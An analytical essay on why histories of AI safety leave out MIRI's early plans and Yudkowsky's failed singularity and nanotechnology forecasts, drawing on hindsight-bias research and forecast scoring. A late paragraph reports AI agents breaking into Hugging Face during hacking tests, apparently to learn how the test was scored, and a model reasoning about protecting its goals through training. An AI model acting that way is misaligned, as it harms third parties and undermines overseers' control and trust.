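A few examples are enough to refute the claim that everyone has forgotten something. MIRI's history page alone shows that not everyone has forgotten the wish to accelerate AI. But the twelve accounts can't show how common an omission is, because nobody chose them at random from everything written about AI safety. Most newspaper articles on the subject contain no history at all, and including them would make the early plans look much more obscure.

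Even a random sample of nine accounts would leave a lot of room for error. If a share q of all accounts mention the race with nanotechnology, the chance that nine random accounts all leave it out is (1 − q)^9, which is 5 per cent when q is about 0.28. So finding no mention in nine accounts would be compatible, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, with more than a quarter of all accounts mentioning it.

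The uncertainty is larger than this because the accounts are not independent. Four of the twelve come from people at MIRI, and two are versions of the same Wikipedia article. Journalists and encyclopedia editors may also repeat the MIRI staff's version of the founding, in which case several accounts reflect one choice about how to tell it.

Several of the longest histories also remain unchecked. They include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), and two books from 2025, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unchecked too. Books have room for dates and motives that a profile or a web page would leave out, so the omissions may well be less common in full-length histories than in the table. If even one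 of these books explains the race with nanotechnology, that part of the story has not been forgotten either, though it is hard to find in shorter accounts.

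## Why the early expectations drop out of the story

A writer may leave an old forecast out of a history because they forgot it, never heard of it, want to hide it, or think it doesn't matter. Asking the writer is one way to find out which. People who have forgotten a forecast get it wrong, people who are hiding one avoid the question or remove the documents, and people who think it irrelevant answer readily but don't bring it up themselves. Hardly anyone seems to have asked the people who wrote the histories of AI safety, so most of the evidence is indirect.

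### How people remember their own predictions

In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, two psychologists asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. They did the same before his visit to Moscow that May, with outcomes such as an agreement on a joint space programme. After each visit, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. Students who couldn't remember an estimate had to give the one they would have made before the visit. Finally, the students marked which events they thought had happened.

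Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, reported that, for events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The bias seemed to grow with time, affecting 67 per cent of students who answered again after about two weeks and 84 per cent of those who answered after several months.

If x is the probability a student first gave and y the typical probability remembered, both in per cent, the results roughly fit two lines:

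y = 54 + 0.37x for events the student believed had happened

y = 7 + 0.63x for events the student believed had not happened

A student who had given an event a 20 per cent chance would typically remember giving it 61 per cent if they later believed it had happened, and about 20 per cent if they didn't.

Hindsight bias was much weaker for events that didn't happen, and a singularity that fails to arrive is one of those. Only 57 per cent of students tended to remember giving such events lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. In the largest class, most students tended to remember giving higher ones.

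In October 2001 Yudkowsky gave a 90 per cent probability to a singularity between 2005 and 2020. According to the second line, a typical student would remember a 90 per cent forecast as about 64 per cent, which is still fairly confident. Hindsight bias also doesn't explain why most histories omit the forecast, since it would lead people to misreport it rather than leave it out. Yudkowsky's own memory was good, since he later recalled his January 2002 forecast exactly.

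Hindsight bias is a better explanation of how people remember the early warnings about AI, because AI did become powerful.

Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that people may barely notice when something fails to happen. They quoted the historian E. H. Carr, who described history as mostly "a record of what people did". A date set for the singularity can pass without making news, and then nobody has a reason to look up who set it.

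Later research suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. This means that the average person who knows an outcome rates it as more predictable than about 65 per cent of people who don't know it do. The effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, which is roughly the same size. It described the effect as small and attributed it mainly to the way people process information rather than to a wish to look good.

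In another experiment, published in 1975, Fischhoff told people how a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas had ended. They then found it hard to judge the likely outcome as if they didn't know it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of this work, with 890 people, and two failed ones.

The usual remedy is to keep a record. In his essay *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky told readers, "You have to write down your predictions in advance." He had posted his own on public mailing lists, so anyone can still check his early dates. Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study, recording their plans before they see the results. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?* Among 351 people presenting posters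 at conferences, results seemed equally expected to those who had preregistered their studies and those who hadn't. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the researchers concluded that psychologists had probably overestimated how general the bias is.

### Groups and encyclopedias

Many histories have several authors, who might correct one another's memories but may also share the same bias. *I knew it all along*, von der Beck's (2018) dissertation on hindsight bias, cites experiments in which groups were at least as biased as individuals. Her studies found that authors with more hindsight bias wrote more biased texts, which could increase readers' bias.

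Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so researchers can compare what editors wrote before and after an event. *Biases in the production and reception of collective knowledge* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for many kinds of event and found no hindsight bias in most articles. The exception was articles about disasters, whose later versions made the event look more foreseeable.

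A second study, *Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019), surveyed people before and after a state election and asked others to rate versions of the Wikipedia article from the same two periods. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias, but the article did not. A text can therefore be less biased than the people who read it, perhaps because Wikipedia's editors have to cite sources and can't rely on what they remember thinking.

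The exception for disasters could matter for AI safety, since many of its historians expect a disaster. Von der Beck found that a plausible guess at what happened can produce about as much of the bias as knowledge does. Her example of an event people make such guesses about was flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014. If a guess about the future works the same way, historians who expect AI to end in catastrophe may already see the past as leading there. This is speculation, because she asked about guesses at what had already happened.

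All these studies measured how likely or foreseeable an outcome seemed, and none counted the failed forecasts that a text leaves out. An article can describe an event without hindsight bias and still leave out everyone who was wrong about it. Wikipedia can therefore do well in these studies even though its article on MIRI omits Yudkowsky's forecasts.

### A different person with the same name

On his website, Yudkowsky asks visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. One reader took this literally and, in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's teenage writing, told someone that a piece from 1993 was by another person with the same name. The reader later admitted the mistake.

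Yudkowsky has used different cutoff years for the work he considers obsolete. On his singularity page, he calls everything from 2002 or earlier obsolete, which includes his clearest forecast, from January 2002. His other notice has an earlier cutoff that leaves this forecast out. He presumably chose these years with his theories in mind, not the dates he had predicted for the singularity.

A forecast is harder to disown than a theory, because even if its author stops believing it, its date still arrives and other people can see whether it was right. But a visitor who reads that the old essays are obsolete has little reason to open them, and so is unlikely to find the dates in them.

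Yudkowsky seems to have started disowning his early work long before its predicted dates had passed, so there is less reason to suspect that he did it to escape failed predictions. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message apparently from 1998, he said he had got "large chunks" of his first essay on the singularity wrong. The page where he calls his work up to 2002 obsolete also describes a book as due to come out in late 2006. The page uses the name MIRI, so he has edited it since, but the label may well date from before the institute's target year of 2008, and long before the end of his range in 2020.

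In *From chump to champ* (2001), Wilson and Ross reported six studies of how people judge themselves over time. Participants criticised their distant past selves more than their current selves, even when ratings made at the time showed no improvement. They also thought they had improved more than their siblings and acquaintances had over the same period. Wilson and Ross argued that looking down on a distant past self helps people think well of themselves now.

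This finding is uncertain. *Change Over Time*, which tried to repeat part of the work, found that people rated themselves and others equally in the past and the present. But the past in that study was only three and a half months earlier, which may be too recent for people to feel that they were a different person then.

*A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals* (Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach, 2024) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve self-esteem. It assumes that good traits are more common than bad ones, while bad traits are more varied. Two versions of the same person are therefore likely to share good traits and differ in bad ones. People who look for ways they have changed will then mostly find faults, even if they have no wish to flatter themselves.

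Yudkowsky's essays about his youth fit the general pattern, since they make him sound more careless than he was. His self-criticism accounts for the notices, but it makes his silence about dates harder to explain. Someone who wants to show how foolish he was at 21 could hardly find a better example than expecting a singularity in 2008.

### Essays that readers couldn't find

Some of the early documents are hard to find in their original form. Yudkowsky wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, but the earliest version one reader could find is from 2000 and includes links he had added to an institute founded that year. Anyone who relies on that version may credit the 17-year-old with ideas he had at 20 or 21. Part of an older text survives because Hanson quoted it in 1998.

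Other early works have moved or disappeared. When a reader compiled a list of Yudkowsky's early writings, many of the links failed, even through a web archive, and someone else had to suggest other addresses. Yudkowsky announced "The Plan to Singularity" with links to his personal web space. The announcement survives in a mailing-list archive run by other people, and a copy of the plan on an unrelated website.

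Missing pages may explain why a journalist with a few days to write a profile gives no early dates, but they don't explain why insiders leave the dates out. Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, could find the old essays in 2012. His history evidently linked to archived copies, because one reader asked why the essays were in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and not on the institute's own servers. Since he was telling people where to find the essays, the institute was probably not trying to hide them.

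The dates also survive in many other places. Much of the evidence is in messages to the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists. These messages are tedious to read, and a historian has to know that they exist, but they are still online.

### Science fiction and the word "singularity"

AI safety researchers have had good reason to worry about seeming ridiculous. Another reader of Muehlhauser's history asked him to introduce Vinge as a professor of computer science as well as a novelist. The reader said that people often dismissed the risk from AI as "straight out of science fiction", so mentioning Vinge's academic post would help a lot. Someone else suggested renaming the section named after Yudkowsky, because outsiders accused the group of worshipping him.

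These readers considered how the history would look to outsiders, but neither asked Muehlhauser to remove a fact that counted against the field. Vinge was a professor, and saying so makes the account more complete.

The institute had a similar problem with its name. When Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed that Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil, and the interview went badly. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013. Yudkowsky later wrote that the word had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and told readers to forget it. Confusion with Kurzweil was reason enough to drop the word, so the failed dates may have had nothing to do with it. But the change made the early forecasts harder to find, because someone who reads about MIRI and the intelligence explosion has no obvious reason to search for old predictions of a singularity.

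Old documents could still damage reputations. In 2017, Kaufman met a machine-learning researcher who had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything the researcher associated with him. The researcher's example was the institute's 2003 recruitment page, which seemed "clearly written by a crank". Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody. Yudkowsky wrote on the page that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", and that he had written much of the page to scare people away. If a recruitment page could still put off a researcher fourteen years later, a failed prediction of when the human era would end presumably could too.

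Concern for reputation could also explain which parts of the story people tell. Yudkowsky's admission that he once tried to build a superhuman AI makes his warnings more persuasive, because he sounds like an enthusiast who changed his mind. Admitting that he expected the singularity in about 2008 makes them less persuasive, because readers may wonder why they should believe him this time. The idea of a race with nanotechnology is just as awkward, because it involved an earlier prediction of disaster that failed. Most accounts include the plan to build AI and leave out the other two, as we would expect if their writers cared about persuading people.

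A writer who wasn't protecting anyone's reputation could easily include the plan to build AI and leave out the race with nanotechnology, because the plan makes a good story in one sentence while the race takes a paragraph to explain. Readers therefore can't tell from this choice whether a writer was protecting a reputation.

### Newcomers and textbooks

Many people came to AI safety after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, and many more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Even in 2017, many of the machine-learning researchers Kaufman spoke to had never heard that anyone was working on risks from superintelligence. A 25-year-old in the field today was born around the time Yudkowsky settled on 2008 as his date for the singularity, and knows the early years only from what others have told them.

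Turnover may have spread the omission, but it doesn't easily explain how it began. Muehlhauser, who worked with Yudkowsky, left Yudkowsky's dates out of a history he wrote in 2012, before either wave of newcomers arrived. Newcomers who relied on his account would have repeated his choice to leave them out.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn described how such choices become standard. He argued that people rewrite textbooks after each scientific revolution, and that the new books mention only the parts of earlier work that readers can easily see as contributing to the problems scientists study now. This gives students the impression that earlier scientists were working on today's problems and that each added something to the answer.

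Scientists can do the same to their own past. One of Kuhn's examples is the chemist John Dalton, whose later recollections suggested that he had long been interested in the proportions in which substances combine. According to Kuhn, Dalton began with questions about the weather and came to the chemical problem only when he was close to solving it. Kuhn didn't accuse textbook writers of dishonesty, and students can learn chemistry without knowing about Dalton's mistakes along the way.

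MIRI's 2025 appeal, for example, counts the institute's first years as research on safety. The race with nanotechnology and the hand-coded design do not fit an account like that.

Kuhn's argument can also explain why most accounts keep the plan to build AI, even though MIRI now wants to stop such projects. A mistake can count as a step forward if it taught somebody something. Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of the plan that way, because giving it up led to the idea that a superhuman AI might not be friendly. The 2008 date taught no such lesson. Kuhn's argument therefore explains what most accounts keep and drop about as well as concern for reputation does, without supposing that anyone was worried about looking foolish.

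### The case that the plans don't matter

The simplest reason to leave out the early plans is that very little came of them. The institute was tiny and never started building the AI, and historians don't describe every plan that was never carried out.

The early dates also have no bearing on the main arguments about AI today. Whether training can reliably give a machine good goals doesn't depend on what a young man expected in 2001, and the argument that it can't is no weaker if his dates were wrong. Many researchers who worry about AI have never relied on his forecasts, so it would be unfair to hold those forecasts against them.

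This defence works for an account of the arguments, but less well for a history of how people came to see the danger, because its readers want to know what those people expected at the time. Muehlhauser evidently thought failed forecasts belonged in such a history, because he included some by early AI scientists. Yudkowsky's forecast had not yet failed in 2012, though, since its range ended eight years later.

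### Forgotten, hidden or thought irrelevant?

Insiders remembered the early expectations. Yudkowsky could still give his old ranges years later, and Muehlhauser knew the Plan well enough to cite it. Outsiders are more likely never to have known about these expectations, though Roose knew there had been a precise prediction and left out only the year.

There is little sign that anyone hid this history. Yudkowsky answered Kaufman's question about the recruitment page, and he opens a bestseller by saying that he tried to build a superintelligence. People at the institute told readers where to find the old essays and labelled them as obsolete. This evidence can't rule out concealment, because successful concealment would leave few traces.

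The remaining explanation, that writers thought the dates didn't matter, fits the evidence best. Most of them probably never decided this consciously. They left the dates out because the story they were telling didn't need them.

Such a judgement can still be biased. People find it easier to call a fact irrelevant when it embarrasses them or their friends, and they may do so sincerely. One check is whether they also ignore the early years when those years are to their credit. In his TED talk, Yudkowsky dated his work on aligning AI from 2001, though on his website he attributes his writings from that year to a different person. The two are consistent, because someone can work on a problem for decades and reject their first answers. But if his work in 2001 counts towards how long he has seen the danger coming, the forecasts he made that year should count as well.

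## How the omissions change the field's record of foresight

The more careful early forecasters gave ranges, but people who compile records of forecasts tend to reduce each range to a single year. The year they choose can determine whether the forecaster looks good or bad.

### Kelly's chart of singularity dates

In 2007, Kevin Kelly of Wired magazine compiled such a record for *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He had read about a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, some of whose colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. Maes had looked up people who had publicly predicted this technology and found that each expected it around the time they would turn seventy. She didn't keep her data, so Kelly and a researcher collected all the singularity dates they could find and plotted them against the forecasters' birth dates.

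In half of the cases, the forecaster would see the predicted singularity if they lived to 100. Kelly proposed a general law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that people mostly expect the technologies they want will arrive within their own lifetimes. If this law explained the early singularity dates, the dates would be evidence of the forecasters' hopes and very little evidence about AI.

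But a lifespan of 100 years is generous. Yudkowsky was born in 1979, so any date up to 2079 would have counted in favour of the law.

The dates on the chart were also unreliable. A reader who knew several forecasters' work objected that Kelly had Bostrom predicting a singularity in 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond. Kelly listed 2070 for Marvin Minsky, who had also estimated 5 to 500 years. He listed 2005 for Yudkowsky, which was the first year of a range that ended in 2020.

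### Two tests of Kelly's law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a larger collection. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 included a date. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of these. Only 12 of those forecasters, or 22 per cent, expected human-level AI within five years before or after their estimated date of death.

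*The Maes-Garreau Law*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports another test on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict it in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, close to zero, so the simple story that frightened people chose convenient dates has little support. AI Impacts added that the law might still hold for predictions about the singularity or copying minds, because these could save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would.

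Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn ranges into single years, and used the midpoint, rounded down. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017, a forecast that has failed, although the range itself does not end for another four years. Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 becomes 2012. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed predictions, quotes a 2001 version of the same range, in which he thought 2008 or 2010 most likely, and lists 2010 as the predicted year. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore counted as 2005, 2010 or 2012, depending on the source.

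The paper became better known for its conclusion that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this was a mistake. A column in the paper's spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

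| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the pattern makes sense, because someone who expects AI in 2150 has little reason to try to build it now or to start a mailing list about it. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* similarly suggests that publication is likely to favour early dates. It also finds that past forecasts were not unusually optimistic, apart from a handful of very early ones. The Singularity Institute's founders were both futurists and aspiring AGI builders, so their early dates are roughly what one would expect from people who choose to found such an institute.

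### Garfinkel's six examples

Ben Garfinkel examined Yudkowsky's record in much more detail. In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to die from AI and could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel thought that many people, especially newcomers, were adopting this view because they trusted Yudkowsky, not because they had weighed the arguments. That June, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he gave six reasons to be wary of deferring to him. Garfinkel put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he still considered extremely high.

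| Garfinkel's example | How he classed it | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and probably kill everyone | Clear-cut | Failed |
| The institute had a good chance of building AGI before 2010 | Clear-cut | Failed |
| AI would advance suddenly, in one place, with little computing power | Disputable | Wrong about computing power, otherwise open |
| The early arguments for AI risk were close to decisive | Disputable | Open |
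| "Coherence arguments" showed that advanced AI would be dangerous | Disputable | Garfinkel might now drop it |
| Yudkowsky had not acknowledged these mistakes | A point about the other five | Partly true |

The third example comes from the 2008 debate with Hanson. Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky had thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This summary is harsher on Yudkowsky than the exchange Garfinkel quotes in a footnote. Hanson had suggested the figure, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude, and more after that. Garfinkel also wrote that the prediction would be extreme even at half the size.

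The fourth example concerns Yudkowsky's confidence. He recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent. Garfinkel thought the arguments at that time depended on AI improving very suddenly, which nobody had shown would happen. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that the arguments required only that AI go from roughly human to far superhuman ability within about ten years, not within a week. If that is correct, the gap in the arguments was smaller than Garfinkel believed.

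Coherence arguments start from the theorem that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as though it were maximising some numerical measure of value. Yudkowsky used such arguments in a 2016 talk to explain why a powerful AI would pursue its goals single-mindedly. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that we can infer very little from the theorem about how an AI will behave, since almost any behaviour maximises something. After the discussion, Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky might have meant the arguments in a more defensible way.

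Yudkowsky had no time to check the post before it appeared. Others defended him against the sixth charge by pointing out that he had repeatedly disowned his early views. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky, in writing about his youth, explained why he took so long to fear AI but did not discuss his bad forecasts. Yudkowsky's 2008 essays support Garfinkel, since they leave out his early singularity dates.

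Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He wrote that cherry-picking is normally bad practice, but he hoped it was fair when the person was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. In a comment under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he later explained that he had meant to list the main belief about technology that drove Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and had used the examples that came to mind first. He then realised that he couldn't show they were representative, so he dropped that claim and added warnings.

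The plan Garfinkel dropped for choosing predictions was better than the one he followed. A rule such as "count the predictions that someone devoted years of work to" is fairly hard to skew in anyone's favour. It would include the nanotechnology forecast and the plan to build an AI, both of which failed, but also Yudkowsky's belief that AI would become one of the most important technologies in history, which Garfinkel's list omits. It would probably exclude the coherence arguments.

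### Should original thinkers be judged by their probabilities?

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, downvoted the post. He thought Yudkowsky was probably overconfident, but considered him one of the world's best few thinkers on a very difficult subject. Ngo argued that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that hindsight bias makes it hard to see how many foolish things other people would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

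Ngo thought people should use experts mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel replied that being original and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities, and that his readers already took AI risk seriously. He said they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5 or 99 per cent.

Shah gave an example of why this matters. Suppose you are deciding whether to spend money on preventing a pandemic that could wipe out humanity. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone anyway, preventing the pandemic saves humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50 per cent, the work keeps more than half of its value. (Shah had heard the figure of 99.99 per cent second-hand, and one of Yudkowsky's colleagues apparently disputed it.)

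Ngo answered with some arithmetic of his own. Suppose a project is worthwhile only if a few of Yudkowsky's main claims are true. Yudkowsky gives them 90 per cent and everybody else gives them 10 per cent. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be could halve his figure to 45 per cent, and then give it 30 per cent of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice the 10 per cent that everyone else gives, and in such an uncertain field a factor of two rarely changes whether a project deserves money. Shah didn't accept this argument as a way to compare projects, because it would also mean that hardly any project could be ten times better than another.

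Ngo's method still needs the failed forecasts. He corrects for overconfidence by dividing by two, but nobody can tell whether two is right without knowing how often Yudkowsky was confident and wrong. Readers of a history that leaves out the early dates would probably correct too little.

Garfinkel also doubted that the first person to take an idea seriously is usually the best judge of whether it is true. For example, the first person to suspect that covid came from a laboratory is not necessarily the most reliable judge of whether it did. Pioneers have thought about their subject the longest, but they may be attached to it, and they may have been early because they believe things before there is enough evidence. The early dates support this worry. Yudkowsky was early to take AI seriously, but he also expected nanotechnology too soon.

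### Two forecasts by one person

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI's rise to superintelligence was 2020, and that nanotechnological war would come before 2015. A commenter on Garfinkel's post quoted this as an example of how bad his predictions were. In 2023 another commenter, who expected the singularity in the 2020s and most likely between 2025 and 2030, replied that the date for AI was one of his good predictions. The second commenter guessed that someone with a median of 2020 would have given the 2020s about a 30 per cent chance and the years from 2025 to 2030 about 15 per cent, while almost everyone else in 1999 would have given those later years no chance, and the smarter ones perhaps 1 per cent. The quoted sentence contains both a failed forecast of war and a date for AI that may turn out to be nearly right.

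A common way to score a forecast is to look at the probability, p, that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

cost in bits = −log₂ p

A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 50 per cent scores 1 bit, one who gave it 25 per cent scores 2 bits, and each further halving adds 1 bit. Lower scores are better.

If 2020 was the median of Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, he gave a 50 per cent chance to the singularity coming after 2020 or never. It had not come by the end of 2020, so he loses 1 bit under logarithmic scoring. But by October 2001 he was putting 90 per cent of his probability between 2005 and 2020. If he split the remaining 10 per cent equally between earlier and later dates, he gave only 5 per cent to what happened and loses 4.3 bits. Even if he put all of it after 2020, he loses 3.3 bits.

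A writer can make Yudkowsky look prescient by mentioning only his 1999 forecast, or foolish by mentioning only his 2001 forecast. The 2001 forecast deserves more weight because he had thought about the question for longer and had deliberately abandoned the later dates. He allowed until 2025 if nobody organised a serious effort, but that year has also passed.

The forecasts can't be fully scored yet, because the singularity may still come soon. The table compares the two forecasts with that of an imaginary sceptic, who in 2001 put the chance of a singularity by 2020 at 1 per cent. The figures for 1999 use the commenter's guess of 30 per cent, and the other divisions of probability after 2020 are invented.

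| Forecaster | Probability of 2021 to 2030 | Probability of later or never | Cost if it comes by 2030 | Cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in 1999 | 30% | 20% | 1.7 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Yudkowsky in 2001 | 4% | 1% | 4.6 bits | 6.6 bits |
| Sceptic | 2% | 97% | 5.6 bits | 0.04 bits |

It is too soon to say that the people who ignored the early singularity forecasts were better judges than the people who made them. If the singularity arrives by the end of 2030, even the 2001 forecast, whose range ended ten years too early, will have been more accurate than the sceptic's. Otherwise, the sceptic's will have been much more accurate.

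We can already say that Yudkowsky was overconfident. Besides the forecast from 2001, he gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and that miss adds at least another 4.3 bits to his penalty. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss by this much only about one time in twenty. Missing both forecasts would happen about once in 400 tries if they were independent, but they weren't, since a person who expects all technology to advance quickly will tend to be wrong about several technologies at once.

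### How easy it is to find a hit or a miss

Suppose a forecaster makes ten independent claims, each with a 20 per cent chance of coming true. The chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

Someone who makes ten independent predictions, each with a one in five chance of being right, has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one right. An admirer who quotes only the successes will make this poor forecaster look impressive.

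A critic can make a good forecaster look bad by listing only the mistakes. Suppose someone makes fifty independent claims and has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each. They will be wrong about ten on average, and the chance of at least six mistakes is about 95 per cent, so a critic who looks hard enough can almost certainly find six bad examples. Yudkowsky has published far more than fifty claims about the future, so we learn little from the number of Garfinkel's examples and more from the size of the mistakes and their importance to Yudkowsky's work.

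The same problem affects groups. The Extropians expected much longer lives, molecular nanotechnology, uploaded minds and superhuman AI. AI has advanced enormously, but the other three remain far from what they hoped. A history of AI safety naturally picks out the Extropians' writing about AI, so its readers see the one success but not the group's other expectations.

The best protection is to agree on the question before anyone knows the answer. By early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had done this for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, and Christiano gave 8 per cent. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast therefore scored at least 1 bit better, though both men had thought the result unlikely. A fair history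 of his forecasts would include this success along with the failure of 2020.

### Four kinds of foresight

Someone can be right about AI in one way and wrong in another, so one overall score would hide too much. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) divides predictions into dates, scenarios, plans, and claims about problems that any AI project would face. A similar division works for the early record, which can be judged on whether people foresaw that AI would matter, how it would be built, what would go wrong, and when it would come.

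The early writers did best at foreseeing that AI would matter. By July 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, and AI is now producing important new mathematics. Vinge and Yudkowsky wrote in the 1990s that machines would overtake people at intellectual work, when few others gave it much thought. Including the early documents in the histories helps the field, because they show that its members made this prediction at the time and didn't just remember making it.

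The documents also show that credit for foreseeing AI's importance should be shared more widely, including with many people who were not especially worried about it. Most of the critics in Hanson's 1998 discussion accepted that superhuman minds were coming, and so did Moravec and Kurzweil, who were not part of the institute.

The field's early predictions were least accurate about how people would build AI. The institute expected a small team to write it by hand, but large companies trained it on enormous amounts of data. A history that leaves out the technical plan makes it look as if the institute had no view on the question, when it actually had a detailed view that was wrong. Such a history also leaves out the main basis for Yudkowsky's date of 2008.

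Other people's confident plans did no better. Armstrong and colleagues examined the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where some of the best scientists of the time planned to make major progress on AI in one summer. They concluded that, by any reasonable standard, the proposal should have been much more reliable than the criticism of AI by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field. Yet Dreyfus was right about many of the difficulties, and the scientists were wildly wrong. In both 1956 and 2001, being clever and well informed about AI was evidently not enough to foresee how hard it would be.

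The early record of predicting what would go wrong is mixed. Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology first and came to see AI itself as the main danger only between 2001 and 2003. Saying that the institute worried about AI from the start credits it with up to three years of foresight it didn't have. The correction is small, since even 2003 was very early.

Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's earlier fear of nanotechnology was strikingly similar to his present view of AI, because in both cases Yudkowsky was highly confident that a new technology would soon kill nearly everyone. The similarity is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence, but a weaker reason to reject his argument about AI, which doesn't depend on nanotechnology arriving by any particular date and which many other researchers have examined for themselves.

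Events in 2026 support part of the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested on hacking. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. In October, the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that a model called GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions in training would shape later models, apparently to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. Both behaviors resemble the tendencies that Omohundro described in 2008. Armstrong and colleagues had judged his predictions much better as warnings of what AI could do than as statements of what it would necessarily do. The GLM-5.3 finding fits that judgment, since the model reasoned this way only occasionally.

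None of this has tested the prediction that superhuman AI will kill everyone, which can't be judged right or wrong until AI can overpower people. METR agreed in October that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited.

The field's record of predicting when AI would arrive depends heavily on whose dates a history includes. Clemmensen's date of 2006 failed, and so did Yudkowsky's range. Kurzweil's date of 2029, Vinge's range and Bostrom's "first third" of the century could still prove right. Volunteers for Armstrong and colleagues checked Kurzweil's other predictions and found them surprisingly accurate, though not nearly as accurate as he claimed.

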